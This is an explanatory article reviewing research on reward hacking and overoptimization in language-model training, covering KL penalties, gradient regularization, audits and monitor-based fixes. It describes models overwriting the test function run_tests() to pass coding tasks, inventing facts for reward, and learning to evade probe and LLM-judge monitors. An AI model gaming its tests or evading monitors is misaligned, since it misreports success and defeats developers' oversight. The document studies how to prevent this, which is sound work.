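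Even with the rule, gradient regularization worked better than unrestrained training. No single formatting check was worth more than 1 point, but together the checks could earn a model 3 points, compared with 2 for a correct answer. Without a limit, the smaller model concentrated too much on formatting. With gradient regularization, its formatting was slightly worse, but it gave more correct answers.

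A similar problem appeared on MATH, a set of harder problems, where the larger model scored 54.8% without a limit and 57.6% with gradient regularization. Between steps 250 and 1,000 of the run without a limit, the model collected reward where it was easiest to earn: accuracy rose from 87.0% to 87.9% in the categories that had been easiest for it and fell from 15.2% to 14.3% in the hardest. Some developers have dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, and these runs suggest a different limit could still help them.

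### A reward learned from preferences

Rules are not available for most of what people ask of an assistant, so Ackermann and colleagues also ran tests on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions. For these tests they used reward models trained on the preferences of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. The table gives the share of responses that GPT-4.1-nano preferred to reference responses.

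| | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No limit | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Here the KL penalty improved performance by 4 to 9 points over training without it. The experimenters tuned its strength for each model size. All the runs also used early stopping based on the win rate during training, so the penalty's benefit was in addition to any gain from early stopping.

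That result is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that a KL penalty only imitates early stopping. The training algorithms may explain the discrepancy. Gao and colleagues used PPO, which already restricts how far the model moves in each update, and they noticed that this restriction seemed to reduce overoptimization more than an explicit KL penalty did. Ackermann and colleagues used a simpler algorithm, in a form without that restriction, so an added penalty had more to contribute. Neither study isolated the effect of this difference, and their models and data also differed.

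Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty at every size, by 1.6 points for the two smaller models and 6.4 for the largest. It also beat the KL penalty in two more runs of the whole process with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, each starting from newly trained reward models. Resets did best in the run with the most accurate reward model. GPT-4.1-nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so any flaws in its judgments would not show up in the scores.

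Gradient regularization added little computing time. In the MATH runs, it lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds. Ackermann and colleagues also compared it with using a larger judge. On GSM8K, the smallest model reached about the same accuracy with regularization and a 1.5-billion-parameter judge as it did with a 4-billion-parameter judge and no regularization. The runs took 84 and 88 minutes, respectively. Neither approach required anyone to find out how the model was exploiting the weaker judge's errors.

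Gradient regularization relies on the assumption that a proxy's errors are steep. Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could favour an optimum that is flat but wrong, and could even cause reward hacking there, though they did not observe this in their experiments. Test tampering in a coding task looks like a plausible case. Once a model has overwritten the function that evaluates its answers, it gets full marks whatever the rest of the program contains, so small changes to the program don't affect its reward. The gradient's length rose as hacking began in the GSM8K runs, but it would stay low on a flat plateau like this, so it would be a misleading warning sign.

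### Tasks that conflict with the old model's habits

A KL penalty should reduce performance most when the reference policy would almost never give the right answer. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested this with an invented task called OpSwap. The model simplifies arithmetic expressions, and in the harder versions the symbols have new meanings. For example, (4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2 normally equals 10. In tier 1, plus and times trade places, and the answer is 8. In tier 3, all four symbols change, and the answer is 2/3.

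The study looked for defences against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Companies that let customers fine-tune their models want to prevent this without stopping customers from teaching the model something new. Most of the tests used supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from example answers and has no reward to hack. These tests show how much a limit interferes with learning, but not whether it prevents reward hacking.

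Kaczér and colleagues compared a KL penalty with several other defences:

- LDIFS penalizes changes in the model's internal activity instead of changes in its outputs.
- Persona-vector steering adds a pattern of internal activity associated with evil behaviour during training, so that the model's own parameters have less reason to move in that direction.
- Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant, for much the same reason.
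- Interleaving mixes ordinary, harmless examples into the training data. A selective version, Interleaving++, picks examples that misaligned models find much less likely than the original model does, and leaves out refusals.

The results in the table are for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, except in the last column, which comes from reinforcement learning on GSM8K with a 3-billion-parameter model. The second column gives the average reduction in harmful answers over four sets of bad training examples.

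| Defence | Reduction in broad misalignment | OpSwap, ordinary symbols | OpSwap, tier 3 | Questions in Faroese | GSM8K after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37.0% | 37.7% | 41.6% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 92% | 48.2% | 0.0% | 44.6% | 87.7% |
| LDIFS | 2% | 36.0% | 37.7% | 39.5% | – |
| Persona vector | 97% | 36.8% | 39.2% | 48.8% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 42% | 35.9% | 38.4% | 43.0% | 91.0% |
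| Interleaving, 5% extra data | 87% | 35.9% | 38.2% | 40.9% | 91.3% |
| Interleaving++, 5% extra data | 94% | 37.1% | 38.5% | 40.3% | – |

With the KL penalty, the model learned none of the changed arithmetic. It scored 0% on tier 1, 1% on tier 2 and 0% on tier 3, the same as before training, whereas it scored between 30% and 38% when trained without a defence. All the other defences left this learning intact. The KL penalty gave the best score of any method on ordinary arithmetic. These are single runs with one penalty strength, so they show that a KL penalty can completely block learning of a task, but not how often it would.

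Faroese has about 70,000 speakers and rarely appears in the later stages of model training, and the untrained model scored 0% on the Faroese questions too. The KL penalty still did not reduce learning on them, so low initial accuracy is evidently a poor guide to how much the penalty will reduce learning. The likely difference is that the Faroese task asks the model to find an answer in a passage, which it already knows how to do in other languages, while OpSwap asks it to replace answers it was confident about. A penalty for departing from the reference policy reduces learning most where that policy is confident in a different answer. Kaczér and colleagues do not establish how often real tasks resemble OpSwap.

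The two defences that blocked the most misalignment both used information about the failure, and neither did much harm to learning on the benign supervised tasks. Interleaving++ needs examples of misaligned models, and persona-vector steering needs a description of the trait to avoid. But persona-vector steering hindered learning from some of the bad examples. After training on harmful legal advice, 3.9% of answers to legal questions were harmful with steering, compared with 22.7% without. In reinforcement learning, the same strength of steering left GSM8K accuracy at 38%, below the 66% the model had scored before training, and at a fifth of that strength the model still learned nothing. Interleaving randomly chosen examples needs no diagnosis and also left learning intact, but it prevented less misalignment than the KL penalty on average and made incoherent answers more common with two of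 the four sets of bad examples.

### How much depends on the setting

Kaczér and colleagues also varied the strength of the KL penalty. The next table shows the effect on models trained on harmful medical advice and, separately, on the GSM8K runs. The third column shows how well the model learned the narrow behaviour in its training data. That behaviour is undesirable, but learning it indicates how much the penalty lets a model learn new things.

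| KL strength | Harmful answers on general questions | Learned medical behaviour | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8% | 51.7% | 90.7% |
| 0.01 | 15.4% | 53.4% | – |
| 0.03 | 10.3% | 52.5% | – |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 35.8% | 87.7% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 6.6% | 78.3% |
| 1.0 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 61.3% |

A weak penalty halved the broad misalignment without reducing what the model learned. Almost eliminating the misalignment required a strength of 0.1, which removed about a third of the learning. Tripling that strength removed most of the remaining learning and reduced misalignment very little further. The tradeoff was better when the training data was insecure code. A strength of 0.03 cut broad misalignment from 4.0% to 0.5%, and the model still learned almost everything it did without a penalty.

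The GSM8K results cover the same range within a single task. At a strength of 0.1, the penalty lowered accuracy by 3 points, which is within the margin of error for a test of 100 problems, even with three training runs. At 1.0, the model ended up less accurate than before training. Penalty strengths aren't directly comparable across experiments, because a penalty's effect depends on the size of the reward. The maximum reward was 9.5 in these runs, but only 5 in the GSM8K runs by Ackermann and colleagues.

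Models trained with a KL penalty can also improve substantially on familiar tasks. Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Aligned Reward*, trained four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on maths problems, using a rule-based reward and a KL penalty. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose by 9 to 16 points, and for one Qwen model it rose from 41.5% to 53.4%. Before training, the models could already solve between a fifth and a half of the problems, which is the situation where, according to the theory, a penalty restricts a model least. The gains don't show how much more the models would have learned without the penalty, because measuring that would require a matching run without it.

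No single figure describes how much a generic limit reduces capability. On familiar maths problems with a rule-based reward, a moderate KL penalty lowered scores by between half a point and 8 points compared with unrestrained training. When the model could game the reward, the same kind of penalty produced a net gain of as much as 54 points. On a task that reversed the model's habits, it kept the model from learning anything. A developer can estimate the last two effects only by knowing something about the reward and the task, although using audited trial runs to choose the penalty's strength would avoid the worst settings.

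Nearly all of these models are small by current standards. Most have between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the largest has 32 billion. Kaczér and colleagues repeated their misalignment tests on the 32-billion-parameter model, with similar results, but not OpSwap. The best evidence on whether the costs change with size comes from Gao and colleagues, who optimized models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger one started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, and both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. If that pattern continued, a limit tuned on a small model would also suit a larger one, and the larger model would have less improvement to lose. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Gao and colleagues think their curves may break down once models are capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

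## How can a correct diagnosis let developers optimize harder?

Developers set a generic limit according to how much damage the proxy's errors could do, so removing some of those errors lets them loosen the limit. A KL penalty on the coding model makes both good and bad ways of passing the tests rarer, but a read-only test file only stops the model from overwriting the tests. Correct programs still get the same reward, and the model has one less way to pass without writing one, so training can go further before hacks outweigh the improvement.

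### How far the limit can move

The best-of-*n* curve from Gao and colleagues, *R* = *d*(*a* − *bd*), where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, illustrates the possible gain. It peaks at *a*²/(4*b*) when *d* = *a*/(2*b*). Suppose a repair halves *b*, the rate at which the proxy's errors reduce the improvement, and leaves *a* unchanged. The peak doubles to *a*²/(2*b*) and moves to *d* = *a*/*b*, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence in nats.

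A developer who makes the repair but leaves the cap at the old peak gets

(*a*/2*b*) × (*a* − (*b*/2)(*a*/2*b*)) = 3*a*²/8*b*,

which is 75% of the new peak and one and a half times the old one. Half of the possible improvement therefore comes from the repair alone, and the other half comes only if the developer also raises the cap.

Reaching the new peak may take an impractical number of draws. By the usual formula for best-of-*n*, if the old peak came at 10 draws, the new one comes at about 740, which may be feasible for a company. If the old peak came at 1,000 draws, the new one comes at about 50 billion. The halving of *b* is also an assumption, since Gao and colleagues did not test how repairing a known fault affects *b*.

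The quantilizer's safety bound is 1/*q* times the harm under the trusted distribution, so reducing that harm similarly lets developers lower *q*. Suppose again that one in 10,000 programs by human programmers is harmful and that *q* = 0.01, so the bound is one in 100. The developers then discover that 99% of the harmful programs work by overwriting the test function, and they make the test file read-only. Only one program in a million is now harmful under the trusted distribution, so they can lower *q* to 0.0001 and still have a bound of one in 100. If scores are normally distributed, the average score of the chosen programs rises from 2.67 to 3.96 standard deviations above the mean.

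The developers could also leave *q* at 0.01. The programs would then score no better than before, but the bound would improve to one in 10,000. Developers can therefore choose whether to use a correct diagnosis to improve capability, safety, or some of both.

### When the diagnosis is wrong

Suppose instead that the harmful programs have nothing to do with the test file. The developers have removed none of the harm but believe they have removed 99% of it, and they lower *q* to 0.0001. The real bound is 10,000 times one in 10,000, which is 1. This is a hundred times higher than the bound they believe they have, and in this example it offers no protection. If they had left *q* at 0.01, the useless repair would have left them as safe as before.

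A partly correct diagnosis has a smaller version of the same problem. If the repair removes 90% of the harm and the developers believe it removed 99%, the real bound is one in ten. In general, if the remaining harm is *k* times the developers' estimate, the real bound is *k* times the one they believe. To loosen the limit safely, developers therefore need to know how much harm other faults still cause, which is harder to establish than whether the repair fixed the fault they found. If *n* random audits find no harmful program, the developers can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*n*. Confirming a rate below one in a million this way takes about three million audits.

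Developers can also make the opposite mistake and blame something useful. *IR³* (2026) describes a method that reconstructs the reward a model seems to have learned and separates it into clean features and hacking features. Developers can then train only on the clean part, subtract the hacking part as a penalty, or cap the hacking part's average. If the method labels a useful feature as a hack, each of these changes trains the model away from good behaviour.

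### Which remedy for which failure?

Developers can use the four categories of Goodhart's law as a first guide to what a repair should change. The table lists the remedies that *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests, along with a question that each category leaves unanswered.

| Category | Suggested remedy | Unanswered question |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Keep optimizing, and use a more accurate proxy if there is one | How likely are very large errors? |
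| Extremal | Choose a high-scoring option that is still close to familiar ones | Is the proxy poorly fitted, or does the relationship itself change? |
| Causal | Select among existing options, or check that raising the proxy raises the goal | Where does the causal link break? |
| Adversarial | Keep the proxy secret, or make it very simple | Which of the other failures is the adversary using? |

For regressional error, developers can also correct their expectations without optimizing any less. Demski and Garrabrant recommend Bayesian reasoning, which here means estimating the true value by subtracting the part of a high score that is probably luck. Garrabrant suggests a second proxy whose errors are independent of the first one's, so that developers can optimize one and use the other to estimate the true result, as they do with a held-out test set.

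Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal failures into two kinds that need different repairs. In the first, someone fitted the proxy to too little data or chose too simple a formula, and the proxy's small errors grow outside the observed range. More data from the new range can correct this. In the second, the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes at some boundary. Their example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. More readings in moderate wind won't help, so the user needs another instrument or has to stay below that wind speed.

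Causal failures also need different fixes. Locking the records would stop a teacher from editing test marks, but not from raising them by drilling general test-taking skills. To prevent that, the school would need a test that depends less on those skills.

Adversarial failures are the hardest to find a remedy for, since an adversary can exploit any of the other three kinds of failure. Garrabrant thinks secrecy may work against people but probably not against a superintelligent system. He also suggests choosing a proxy so simple, and optimizing it so hard, that an adversary has almost no influence over which option is selected, though he stresses that this is not a good plan.

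Developers may not be able to tell from training results which category of failure they face. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better. This is a causal failure, but in their experiments it would have looked like a regressional one. A developer who mistook it for ordinary noise would keep optimizing, when the better fix is to stop rewarding length.

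### Light and heavy tails

Even when developers correctly diagnose a failure as "regressional", the safety of hard optimization also depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as it does for financial returns. A normal distribution has a light tail.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a LessWrong post, explains how the distribution of errors affects whether selecting harder on a proxy helps. It treats the proxy score as the true value plus an independent error. Under a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of results at least 4 standard deviations above the mean are also at least 5 above it. If the true value and the error are both normally distributed, extreme values are so rare that a very high score usually combines a fairly high true value with a fairly large error,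 and selecting harder raises both. With heavy tails, a very high score is more likely to come from one extreme value than from two moderate ones. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, the highest scores come almost entirely from error, and the average true value falls back to what it would be with no selection.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove versions of both results in *Catastrophic Goodhart* and extend them to training with a KL penalty. If the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens. In that case, limiting optimization reduces performance without any benefit. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, but no more true reward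 than the reference policy.

An example shows how a small KL divergence can allow such a large change. Suppose that under the reference policy the error exceeds any value *t* above 1 with probability 1/*t*³. A new policy produces errors above 1,000 in 1% of its responses and otherwise behaves as before. Those errors average 1,500, so the average proxy reward rises by about 15. The KL divergence is

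0.01 × log(0.01/10⁻⁹) + 0.99 × log(0.99) ≈ 0.15 nats.

Another policy could produce errors above a million in one response in 100,000. The average proxy reward would again rise by about 15, but the KL divergence would be only 0.0003 nats. If the error were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the same increase would take about 150 nats. So when errors are heavy-tailed, tightening the KL limit does not rule out bad policies, because a policy with rarer and more extreme errors always fits within it.

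Kwa and colleagues argue that training with a cap on KL divergence could produce no lasting gain in true reward. In their argument, a model can change the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it hacks, and how extreme its hacks are. Improving ordinary responses uses up some of the permitted KL divergence. Once the hacks are extreme enough, the model gains more proxy reward by giving up those improvements and using that divergence for hacks. The argument is informal, and they are less sure about a KL penalty without a cap, where the result depends on how training proceeds. They think proxy reward and KL divergence will probably both keep growing in that case, which might leave room for true reward to improve.

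*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest scores. Someone choosing among the top-scoring options would then do better to pick a lower-scoring one. When errors are normally distributed, the paper finds only a weak effect.

Knowing how heavy the tail is also helps developers choose which divergence to limit. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) recommends replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which grows much faster when a policy makes a very rare response common. In the example above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 11.5 nats for the first policy and 18.4 for the second, so the more extreme policy is now further from the reference. The paper proves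 that a fixed Rényi limit keeps the proxy reward bounded for a class of distributions that includes many heavy-tailed ones but not power laws. This doesn't guarantee that the true reward improves.

Developers can instead remove the heavy tail by capping the reward. Kwa and colleagues note that researchers who train agents on Atari games commonly clip each change in score to between −1 and 1. They also note that clipping would harm a stock-trading agent, because its rewards would no longer reflect the full size of very large gains and losses, which are real and matter most. Developers therefore need to know whether extreme rewards are errors before clipping them.

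Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. In the most realistic test, the larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model were close to normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best of these in 1% of responses would take more than 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03 points, which is far from the catastrophic case. However, one test on random text was ambiguous, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs.

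If reward models have light-tailed errors, the theory seems to predict no overoptimization, yet Gao and colleagues observed it repeatedly. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors are not independent of the true reward. In their example, the proxy scores middling responses noisily and all others exactly. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores go almost entirely to middling responses with large positive errors, and stronger selection does not recover the excellent ones. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* adds that selection can do worse on average than choosing at random, but only if the errors are not independent. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) defines these different outcomes without assuming independence.

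A developer who finds that the reward has light tails still needs to know whether its errors favour bad responses before removing the limit on optimization.

### Why pass/fail results are not enough

The error of a verifier that awards 0 or 1 has no long tail, but it depends strongly on whether the program is correct. Among the programs that pass, the error is 0 if the program is correct and 1 if it is a hack. Moya and colleagues analyse this case by dividing responses into correct ones, hacks and rejected ones, and assuming that the verifier never rejects a correct response. The pass rate is then the probability of a correct response plus the probability of a hack. Training increases this sum, and the reward favours neither correct responses nor hacks over the other.

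Which part grows faster depends on how the responses are related inside the model. Let *s*_C, *s*_H and *s*_R be the directions in which a small change to the model's parameters most increases the log-probability of correct responses, hacks and rejected responses. If *h* is the share of passes that are hacks, it grows exactly when

(*s*_H − *s*_C) · (*s*_C − *s*_R) + *h* ‖*s*_H − *s*_C‖² > 0.

Moya and colleagues call the second term hack bias. Hacks contribute to each update in proportion to their share of passes, so training favours them more as that share grows. The first term, leakage, is positive when the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct responses. It can also be negative, in which case it counteracts hacking.

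In a small simulation where the correct label of every response was known, two-thirds of responses passed at the start. When hacks made up 10% of those initial passes, correctness improved throughout the run. At 30% it improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined from the start. Removing most hacks before training could therefore let developers continue a run they would otherwise have to stop early. The outcome also depends on the features of the rejected responses. With hacks fixed at 30% of initial passes, changing only those features was enough to make the decline start earlier or prevent it.

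Developers want to make hacks rarer without making correct responses rarer. Moya and colleagues call this selective control and prove that no method can guarantee it from the verifier's results alone. Suppose programs come in two styles, A and B, and the verifier passes both. In one possible world, A is correct and B is a hack, and in another the reverse is true. If the random choices are the same, training produces the same responses, rewards and gradients in both worlds, so any method that relies only on these records makes the same adjustments in both. An adjustment that makes B rarer while preserving A works in the first world but makes correct programs rarer in the second.

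By the same argument, no one can tell from the records whether a passing response is a hack, or whether there are any hacks at all. Collecting more results from the same verifier doesn't help, because the two worlds still produce identical records.

This limit applies to guarantees that must hold in every world consistent with the verifier's results. A monitor can still succeed on a particular task if its designers know more than those results show. For example, developers who know that no legitimate solution overwrites `run_tests()` have ruled out the worlds where overwriting is correct. The proof therefore isn't an argument against a diagnosed fix, which supplies this kind of information.

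It does apply to regularization, since a KL penalty is the same in both worlds. The penalty can guarantee that the hack rate does not change much. If the KL divergence from the reference policy is *K* nats, the probability of a hack differs from the reference policy's by at most √(*K*/2). To guarantee a change of no more than 10 percentage points, *K* must be at most 0.02 nats, but raising a pass rate from 10% to 90% takes at least 1.76 nats. A penalty strong enough to give that guarantee would rule out most useful learning.

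Staying close to the reference policy can also be harmful when training would have reduced hacking anyway. In one such experiment, reported in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), strengthening the KL penalty to 0.3 returned the model to its original mix of correct and hacked passes, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

Gradient regularization has the same limitation, because it uses only the reward and its slopes. Moya and colleagues ran it in their simulation and evaluated each run under two opposite sets of correctness labels. The strength of the regularization determined which set of labels it helped under, and no update achieved selective control under both. This result is consistent with the gains Ackermann and colleagues measured on particular tasks, where steep rewards may well have been a sign of errors.

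### Correcting training with audits

Moya and colleagues get the missing information from audits, using a method called projected audit correction. Each training step involves two directions. The first, *g*, is the change in parameters that raises the pass rate fastest, and the second, *k*, is the change that raises the probability of hacks fastest. They estimate *k* from the audited responses.

The simplest correction follows *g* and subtracts a multiple of *k*. But correct responses and hacks depend on the same parameters, so this can make both rarer. The projected version first removes the part of *k* that lies along *g*, leaving

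*v* = *k* − (*g* · *k*/‖*g*‖²) *g*.

Subtracting a multiple of *v* does not change how fast the pass rate is rising at that moment. Every pass is either correct or a hack, so any probability the correction takes from hacks goes to correct responses. Suppose an ordinary update would raise hacks by 2 percentage points and correct responses by 1, for a 3-point rise in the pass rate. If the correction takes 3 points from hacks, the pass rate still rises by 3, but hacks fall by 1 and correct responses rise by 4.

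This does not limit the total amount of optimization, because training continues to raise the pass rate. It also does not require a full diagnosis. The audits have to establish which responses are wrong, but not why the verifier accepted them.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The audits are accurate and cover every hack that the model produces.
- The correction remains strong enough throughout training to overcome the pressure towards hacks. If *k* points exactly along *g*, the projection leaves nothing to subtract.
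- Training follows exact gradients in very small steps.
- The verifier stays the same and never rejects a correct response. If it did, the share of correct responses could fall even while hacks were declining.

Developers can estimate *k* by auditing a random sample of passing responses instead of all of them. If they audit each response with a known probability, such as one in four, and count each hack they find four times, the estimate is right on average. The estimate becomes noisy when audits are rare, and it can't correct for a kind of hack that auditors never check or always misjudge.

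Moya and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a given rule, producing a 12-digit answer. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so the model could pass by copying it. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. The table gives averages over five runs of 20 training rounds each.

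| Training | Passes | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| No audits | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction, all passes audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Correction without projection, all passes audited | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Correction without projection, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

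Training without audits brought the pass rate close to 100% but almost eliminated correct answers. Adding audits led to a similar pass rate, with nearly all answers correct. Auditing a quarter of the passes took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for auditing every pass, and lowered correctness by only 2 points.

The projection helped the model learn sooner but did not improve the final results. After five rounds with full auditing, correctness on a separate set of prompts was 85.0% with projection and 65.6% without. Since the projection mainly affects the speed of learning, the large difference from ordinary training therefore comes from the information in the audits.

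This toy task makes auditing unusually easy. A program can check the whole answer instantly and without error, while auditing a large software project might take an expert hours. The task has one obvious hack, which the experimenters had taught the model, so more than half of the initial passes were hacks. If only one pass in 10,000 were a hack, 72 random audits would have less than a 1% chance of finding one. The experiment didn't include a run with a KL penalty, so it doesn't measure how much better a model would perform if it were trained with audits instead of a generic limit.

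## What have diagnosed fixes achieved in training, and what did they cost?

The experimenters who let Qwen3-4B overwrite `run_tests()` used the same setup to compare remedies, and published their first results in December 2025. Because they had built the loophole themselves, the results show what a fix can do when the diagnosis is complete. An outside user reports that the setup replicates on the page for *mitigating reward hacking through rl training interventions*, the project's Manifund request for computing funds.

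### Penalizing or discarding hacks

The model trained for 200 steps on 992 medium and hard LeetCode problems. A program earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for correct formatting. Before training, the model tried to overwrite the tests in about 0.1% of responses. After training without a remedy, 79% of responses were hacks, and another 14% solved the problem but overwrote the tests anyway.

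The experimenters counted a program as a hack if it passed the model's own version of the tests but failed the real ones. They tried two ways of handling a flagged program. The penalty subtracted 3 points, which cancelled the reward for passing. Screening dropped the program from the batch, so the model learned nothing from it. They ran each version three times and compared it with a baseline, the same model trained with the loophole closed.

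With a perfect monitor, hacking fell to about zero under the penalty and to 0.9% under screening. Both versions also solved significantly more problems than the baseline, which surprised the experimenters. They suggest that hacking may be associated with poor reasoning in general, or that the baseline model also wastes effort writing test functions, but they did not establish the cause. On these figures, the fix did not reduce capability, even compared with training on a sound reward.

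The perfect monitor detects hacks by running the real tests. A developer who can run those tests on every program could base the reward on them instead. The result shows that punishing the right programs does not in itself damage learning, but in practice developers have to use monitors that make mistakes.

### How a monitor's mistakes reduce performance

To study those mistakes, the experimenters flipped some of the perfect monitor's verdicts at random. With a penalty and a monitor that was 90% accurate, hacking took over in one run of three, and the average hacking rate was 15%. Less accurate monitors also produced models that were worse at programming. The correlation between a monitor's accuracy during training and the model's final performance was 0.75 for penalties and 0.83 for screening. Penalizing a program that doesn't hack discourages whatever the program contained, and screening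 it out wastes a useful example.

At the same accuracy, screening preserved about 2 percentage points more performance than a penalty but prevented hacking less reliably. Hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. When a monitor discards most of a batch, the few hacks it misses can dominate what remains.

A short calculation shows when a penalty is large enough. Suppose the monitor catches a share *r* of hacks and wrongly flags a share *f* of honest attempts, the penalty is *w* times the 3-point reward for passing, and an honest attempt succeeds with probability *s*. The average rewards are

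hack: 0.5 + 3 − 3*wr*

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3*s* − 3*wf*

so honest work earns more only if

*s* > 1 − *w*(*r* − *f*).

With *w* = 1 and a monitor that is 90% accurate on both honest programs and hacks, the model must solve more than 20% of its problems before honesty receives more reward than hacking. Its success rate was about 20% at the start of training, so it is unsurprising that one run went wrong. The threshold rises to 60% at 70% accuracy, and at 50% accuracy hacking receives more reward however large the penalty is. The experimenters suggest raising the penalty from 3 to 4 points for the 90% monitor, which would lower a hack's average reward from 0.8 to −0.1. They warn that this would also penalize wrongly flagged honest programs more heavily.

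They also tested two monitors that didn't need the real tests. The first was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. It was only 80% accurate during training, but the runs that used it for a penalty had almost no hacking. The second was a judge, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which classified each program as a hack or not. It caught most hacks, but its accuracy during training was only about 50%. Using the judge for a penalty gave some protection against hacking, but two of the three runs that used it for screening ended in hacking. With either method, the model learned significantly less programming than it did with the probe or the perfect monitor.

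The benchmark compared these remedies with no fix and with a closed loophole, but not with KL penalties of different strengths. It therefore doesn't show whether a generic limit would have preserved more performance.

### Monitors that know less about the fault

The probe in the first benchmark was trained on examples of this loophole and two similar ones, and the judge was told to look for overwritten tests. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* repeated the coding experiment with monitors that had less information. The new probe was trained on general examples of deception and flattery, and the new judge, Qwen3 235B, was given only a generic description of reward hacking. The experimenters doubled the training to 400 steps and ran each version ten times.

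Most runs with these monitors still ended in hacking. Models trained with the judge were slightly better at programming than before training, and those trained with the probe were slightly worse. The baseline without the loophole did far better than either.

The formula above explains part of this. On a test set of programs, the general probe caught 51% of hacks and wrongly flagged about 10% of the other programs. With a penalty equal to the reward for passing, hacking earns more unless the model can solve about 59% of its problems, and at the start it could solve 20%. A probe trained on hacks from this loophole caught 92%. If it wrongly flags about 5% of the other programs, the threshold falls to 13%, which the model could already meet. The specific probe suppressed hacking in training, but it could be built only after the experimenters had let three runs hack freely to collect examples.

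Models also learned to evade monitors, including some that had been highly accurate before training. The hacks shifted during training towards forms that the judge tended to misclassify, and the internal activity that the probes measured shifted too. Simulated monitors with random errors and 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because random errors contain no pattern for the model to learn. Changing the judge may not solve the problem, because in three runs where the judge's accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of three other judges that the model had never trained against fell by 30 to 34%.

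Training with a more capable judge sacrificed less accuracy. The model solved 19.4% of test problems after training with GLM 5.1 as the judge, 12.7% after training with Qwen3 235B, and roughly 12% before training. Larger penalties suppressed hacking better but increased the pressure to evade detection. At the strongest setting, with a penalty that rose with the monitor's score, 40% of runs degenerated and the model gave almost no correct answers. Screening with a probe avoided the shift in internal activity, though the model could still hack in ways the probe had never recognized.

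### Two further tasks

An intermediate version of the work, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, added a medical task and reported that the best remedies performed about as well as training without the loophole. The latest version also includes a biography task, and the experimenters used the medical and biography tasks to test what they had learned from the coding task. They made the monitors more sensitive, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and used a stronger judge or, where the monitor was a probe, screening.

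In the medical task, patients suggest a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. The model earns 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer and half a point for agreeing with the patient when the patient is wrong. Models trained without a fix learned to agree with patients too often. The improved judge reduced hacking by 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with no loss of medical accuracy. The improved probe reduced hacking by 22 percentage points but also lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point.

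In the biography task, the model writes a paragraph about a famous person and earns reward for the number of factual claims, the share that are true, and the quality of the writing. The loophole is that the number of claims counts double, which led the model to invent facts. The improved judge cut hacking by 86 points, the improved probe by only 9. The table gives average scores from 0 to 1.

| | Before training | Sound reward | Flawed reward, no monitor | Flawed reward, improved judge |
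|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of claims | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| Share of claims supported | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Writing quality | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.55 |

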